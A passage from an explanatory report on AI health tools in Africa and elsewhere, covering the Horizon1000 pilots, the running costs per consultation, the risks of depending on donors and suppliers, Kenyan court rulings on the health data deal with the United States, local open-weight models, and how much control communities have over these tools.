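OpenAI supplies the technology, and the Gates Foundation coordinates the work with governments. Particle.news' *Gates Foundation and OpenAI Launch $50 Million Horizon1000* reports that Rwanda planned to start by testing tools for tasks such as transcription and triage in more than 50 clinics. In July 2026, allAfrica still described the Rwandan work as a pilot. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, said in September that the work would soon include other African countries (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*). HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) lists Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as next. Fifty clinics would be 5% of the target, with about two years left. The partners do not appear to have published any results for patients.

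In September 2026 the foundation also pledged at least $1 billion for AI over two years, including about $400 million for health. The health money will pay for decision support and diagnostic tools, but also for drug and vaccine discovery, according to the announcement carried in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Even if all of it went to clinics, about $200 million a year would replace only 2.5–4% of the fall in bilateral aid that the OECD projects. Suzman said that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

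In Rwanda, drones deliver blood to remote clinics in minutes, but aid cuts were about to close some of the rural clinics that receive it, according to an NPR report cited by Rinaldi (2026) in *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA*. An AI tool for health workers also needs a clinic that is open and staffed.

Donated AI credits can leave developers dependent on the donor's model. *Anthropic, Gates Foundation Commit $200 Million to AI Public Goods* (Particle.news) reports that the Gates Foundation and Anthropic have committed $200 million over four years, with Anthropic providing technical staff and credits for its Claude models. When the credits run out, a developer who used them to build a tool will have to pay for Claude or switch models. The partners also plan to release language data and tests that anyone can use with any model, which should make switching easier.

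### The cost of a million consultations

AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trial, cost about four cents per patient to run. At that price, a million consultations would cost $40,000 in model fees. The table adds invented figures for the other yearly costs at 200 rural clinics that each see 5,000 patients a year.

| Yearly cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | 1,000,000 consultations at $0.04 | $40,000 |
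| Tablets | 400 at $240, replaced every three years | $32,000 |
| Internet connections | 200 clinics at $30 a month | $72,000 |
| Electronic records | 200 clinics at $500 | $100,000 |
| Training | 400 health workers at $150 | $60,000 |
| Upkeep and safety checks | Five staff at $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | | $454,000 |

Each consultation costs about 45 cents, and the model accounts for only 9% of that. A free model would therefore save the ministry very little, but a tenfold increase in the model's price would raise the total by about 80%.

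Penda's clinics appeared to save 15 cents per patient on antibiotics, which would cover a third of the full cost in this example. The government, patients or donors would have to pay the rest.

The example also leaves out setup costs, such as wiring a clinic for power and digitizing its paper records. Horizon1000's $50,000 per clinic is about 22 times the yearly cost per clinic in the table, which suggests that introducing these tools is expensive.

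A ministry could instead spend the $454,000 on about 90 nurses at $5,000 a year each, fewer than one for every two clinics. The AI tool could reach all 200 clinics, so it might be the better purchase if it improved patients' health, but the Kenyan trial could not show that it did.

### Who pays when the grant ends?

A ministry that accepts a free AI tool may later have to pay its running costs. Under the health agreements that the United States has offered since late 2025, American funding for frontline workers continues for one more year. Governments then gradually take over the cost, at a pace that depends on their income, according to Munga and Rosero, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The tool's upkeep would compete with those workers' salaries for funding.

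Kenya tried to fund its digital health system domestically by deducting a 2% fee from its public health insurer, the Social Health Authority. In November 2026 the High Court ruled the fee unconstitutional because the government had introduced it without adequate public participation, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The judge gave the government 120 days to fix this. The fee would make Kenya less dependent on donors, but it would also take money that the insurer could spend on care.

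Governments can also borrow. Regional development banks increased their health funding by an estimated 32% in 2026, Think Global Health reports. These banks and the World Bank may become the main outside source of health money, according to *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). In that article, campaigners warned that countries could be exchanging grants for debt on mostly unpublished terms. A loan may make sense for a hospital building that lasts 40 years, but it is riskier for software, which could be out of date long before the country finishes repaying.

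Access also depends on the supplier, which can choose which countries get a product and at what price, and can change these terms later. OpenAI gives its ChatGPT product for clinicians free to verified medical professionals in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). Babyl's service in Rwanda stopped after its British parent company failed, despite a ten-year agreement with the country.

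The Gates Foundation tries to limit this risk. It requires companies it works with to offer what they develop to poorer countries without a markup, and Suzman prefers open-source tools that work with other systems, according to The Republic, an American newspaper. But the price can still rise if the company's costs do. A ministry could protect itself by writing a long notice period into the contract, keeping its records in a standard format and testing a second model in advance. Without a tested replacement, it might have to choose between paying more and giving health workers a model whose mistakes nobody has measured.

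### Foreign doctors and foreign engineers

AI may reduce dependence on foreign specialists. Software that reads chest X-rays can replace a distant radiologist for one task, and AI ultrasound tools let midwives date a pregnancy without a sonographer. But the clinic then needs people who can set thresholds, translate advice, repair equipment and notice when the software makes errors.

If engineers in Kigali or Kampala can do this work, their countries gain skills that may outlast the grant. Several funders are paying for such skills. The Gates Foundation has promised up to $7.5 million over three years for a centre in Rwanda that helps AI projects grow, allAfrica reports. It has also given nearly 50 projects up to $100,000 each to use AI on problems in health and development (Gates Foundation, *Making AI work for more people*, 2026). With the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome, it is spending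 $60 million on studies of AI health tools, led by researchers in the countries that would use them (Gates Foundation, *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI*, 2026).

The $60 million may be especially useful because a ministry with its own evaluators doesn't have to rely on a company's claim that its tool works. However, local researchers still depend on foreign foundations for funding. The new experts serving a remote village may also live in the capital, two days' travel away.

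A project can rely less on outside expertise and still need outside money. Universidad Galileo developed NatalIA, the ultrasound system for midwives in Guatemala, in the same country as its users, but Canada's IDRC funds the project. If the IDRC withdrew, the university would keep its knowledge but would need another funder.

### Health data and American aid

Donors can also ask for data. Kenya signed a health agreement with the United States on 4 December 2025, the first in a series of such deals (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2025, *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*). The agreement promised help with HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and other infectious diseases, and listed self-reliance among its aims. Countries that sign these deals must raise their own health spending and build data systems that can track diseases. Kenya also signed a separate data-sharing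 agreement.

The Consumers Federation of Kenya asked the High Court to stop the deal until the government dealt with concerns about the safety of people's health data. It wanted decisions based on Kenyan data to be "public, auditable and jointly supervised", with consumer representatives involved, according to Creamer Media (2025). The case then moved back and forth:

- In December 2025, one High Court judge suspended the parts of the deal that involved sharing sensitive health data. On 19 December another judge, hearing a senator's petition, halted the whole framework, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch*.
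- In October 2026 the Court of Appeal lifted the second order. It ruled that stopping the programme could endanger people who needed treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).
- On 8 December 2026 the High Court declared the deal void with immediate effect, because the process behind it had breached Article 10 of the constitution, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Article 10 sets out national values, including public participation.

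The government could still appeal or negotiate a new agreement with proper consultation. The ruling concerned how officials made the deal, so it doesn't settle what data Kenya may share. News reports value the deal at $1.6 billion or $2.5 billion, and the smaller figure appears to be the American share.

Two weeks before the ruling, the American envoy Carla Benini said that the patient data were anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026). Anonymising reduces the risk but may not remove it. If a village has only one woman in her thirties on treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis, a record of her age, sex, village and drugs identifies her even without her name. JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026), a commentary on the agreement in light of AI, lists profiling, discrimination and loss of anonymity among the dangers of poorly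 protected health data.

Anonymised records can also be valuable to companies that train AI models, which is the danger Sekalala and Chatikobo described. A government could allow disease tracking but forbid commercial use, or require companies to share the benefits of any product they build with the records.

The appeal ruling also shows how dependence on donor money can limit a country's choices about data. The judges had to weigh privacy against the lives of patients on donor-funded drugs. A country that paid for its own HIV treatment could refuse a data agreement without putting patients at risk. AI can't provide that freedom, and by making health data more valuable, it may give donors and companies more reason to ask for it.

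Governments have some power over data and technology. Gitonga reports in *Court blocks Rology operations over health data compliance failures* that a Kenyan court directed the authorities to halt the operations of Rology, a health technology company, over failures to comply with health data rules. In April 2025, Rwanda opened a National Health Intelligence Centre, which applies AI to the country's health data. Neither of these national measures gives a village a say in what happens to its records.

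### Models that run on local computers

A health ministry can reduce its dependence on a supplier by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. The developer can't raise the price of that copy or switch it off. Patients' details can stay in the country. The model changes only when the ministry changes it, so safety tests stay valid for longer. If the computer is in the clinic, the model also works without the internet.

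Some of these models are good enough to be useful, as MedGemma was in the Kenyan test of written advice. But Meditron failed in Kinyarwanda, so a ministry has to test a model in its country's languages before using it.

| Type of tool | Fee for each use | Works offline | What may still come from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial LLM in a data centre | Usually | No | The model, computing power and updates |
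| Open-weight LLM on a local computer | No | Yes | The original model, new versions, chips and computers |
| App with fixed rules on a tablet | Not usually | Yes | Tablets and sometimes software developers |

Apps with fixed rules are the oldest of these options, and one was part of the programme in Lesotho that improved blood pressure control. They can't answer unexpected questions, but a ministry can read and change every rule without an AI engineer.

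Running an LLM locally can cost a small community more than paying a foreign company. Suppose a server costs $12,000 and lasts four years, electricity and repairs cost $2,000 a year, and half of a technician's salary costs $10,000 a year. The total is $15,000 a year, which would buy 375,000 consultations from a company charging four cents each. A district with 50,000 consultations a year would pay the company only $2,000, less than a seventh of the cost of its own server. A country with a million consultations a year would pay $40,000 in fees but could run two servers for $30,000. Open-weight models therefore make independence easier for a health ministry than for a village, unless the village can use a model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

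Even a country with its own servers would occasionally need new models, and many of the strongest open-weight ones come from China. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A ministry could keep using a model it had already downloaded, but its next one might depend on a licence from Beijing or on whether an American company still published its models.

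Relying on others to release new models is still a weaker form of dependence than relying on a service with a monthly bill. If no new models appeared, the old one would slowly become outdated, but the clinic could keep using it. Rising prices for memory chips would do more harm, because the country must import replacements when its computers fail.

### Consultation and control

Codesign can make a tool easier to use, as it did with the short lessons for P&P Care, a chatbot in China. The community members who helped design the chatbot could influence the lessons and the interface, but they had no say over the price of the OpenAI model it ran on or whether OpenAI would keep offering that model.

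Much of what funders promise communities is also closer to consultation than control. Suzman writes in the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026) that the data, infrastructure and markets behind AI are concentrated in a few rich countries, and that progress starts with listening to communities. In its September announcement, the foundation goes further on data, saying that countries and communities should decide how to manage it. Yet the foundation had already decided to divide its $1 billion between health, education, agriculture and language data, so a village that needed a second nurse more than an AI tool could not redirect the money to hire one.

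Pollard reported that Gates has acknowledged a "potential bias" because he still has financial ties to the technology industry, but says profit does not motivate his views. Even a donor with no such ties would have its own priorities. Part of the argument for decolonising global health is that even people with good intentions should not make these decisions for others.

A practical test of a community's power over a tool is what its clinic committee can do if it dislikes the tool. A committee that can only fill in a survey has been consulted at most. It has some power if it can see reports of the tool's mistakes, demand changes or stop using it, and much more if it can spend the money on something else. The codesign projects described here gave people influence over how a tool works, but there is little sign that they gave communities control over money, data or the choice of supplier.

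John Halamka of Mayo Clinic Platform, part of an American hospital group, told The Republic that local authorities should be able to develop and adapt AI models for their own populations. That would let people closer to patients make the decisions, but few villages have the staff to train a model or negotiate with a large company. A regional or national body can negotiate lower prices and employ engineers, while local committees decide whether and how to use the tool.

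Local control has its own risks. A few powerful families may dominate a committee, and its members may refuse to fund contraception advice or want to see patients' private questions. Patients would need legal rights that a committee could not overrule.

As a trial, a ministry could give each clinic committee a small budget to spend on the AI tool, drugs, transport or anything else its patients need. If most committees chose a motorcycle to carry patients to hospital, the ministry would have good reason to doubt that the tool was what patients needed most.
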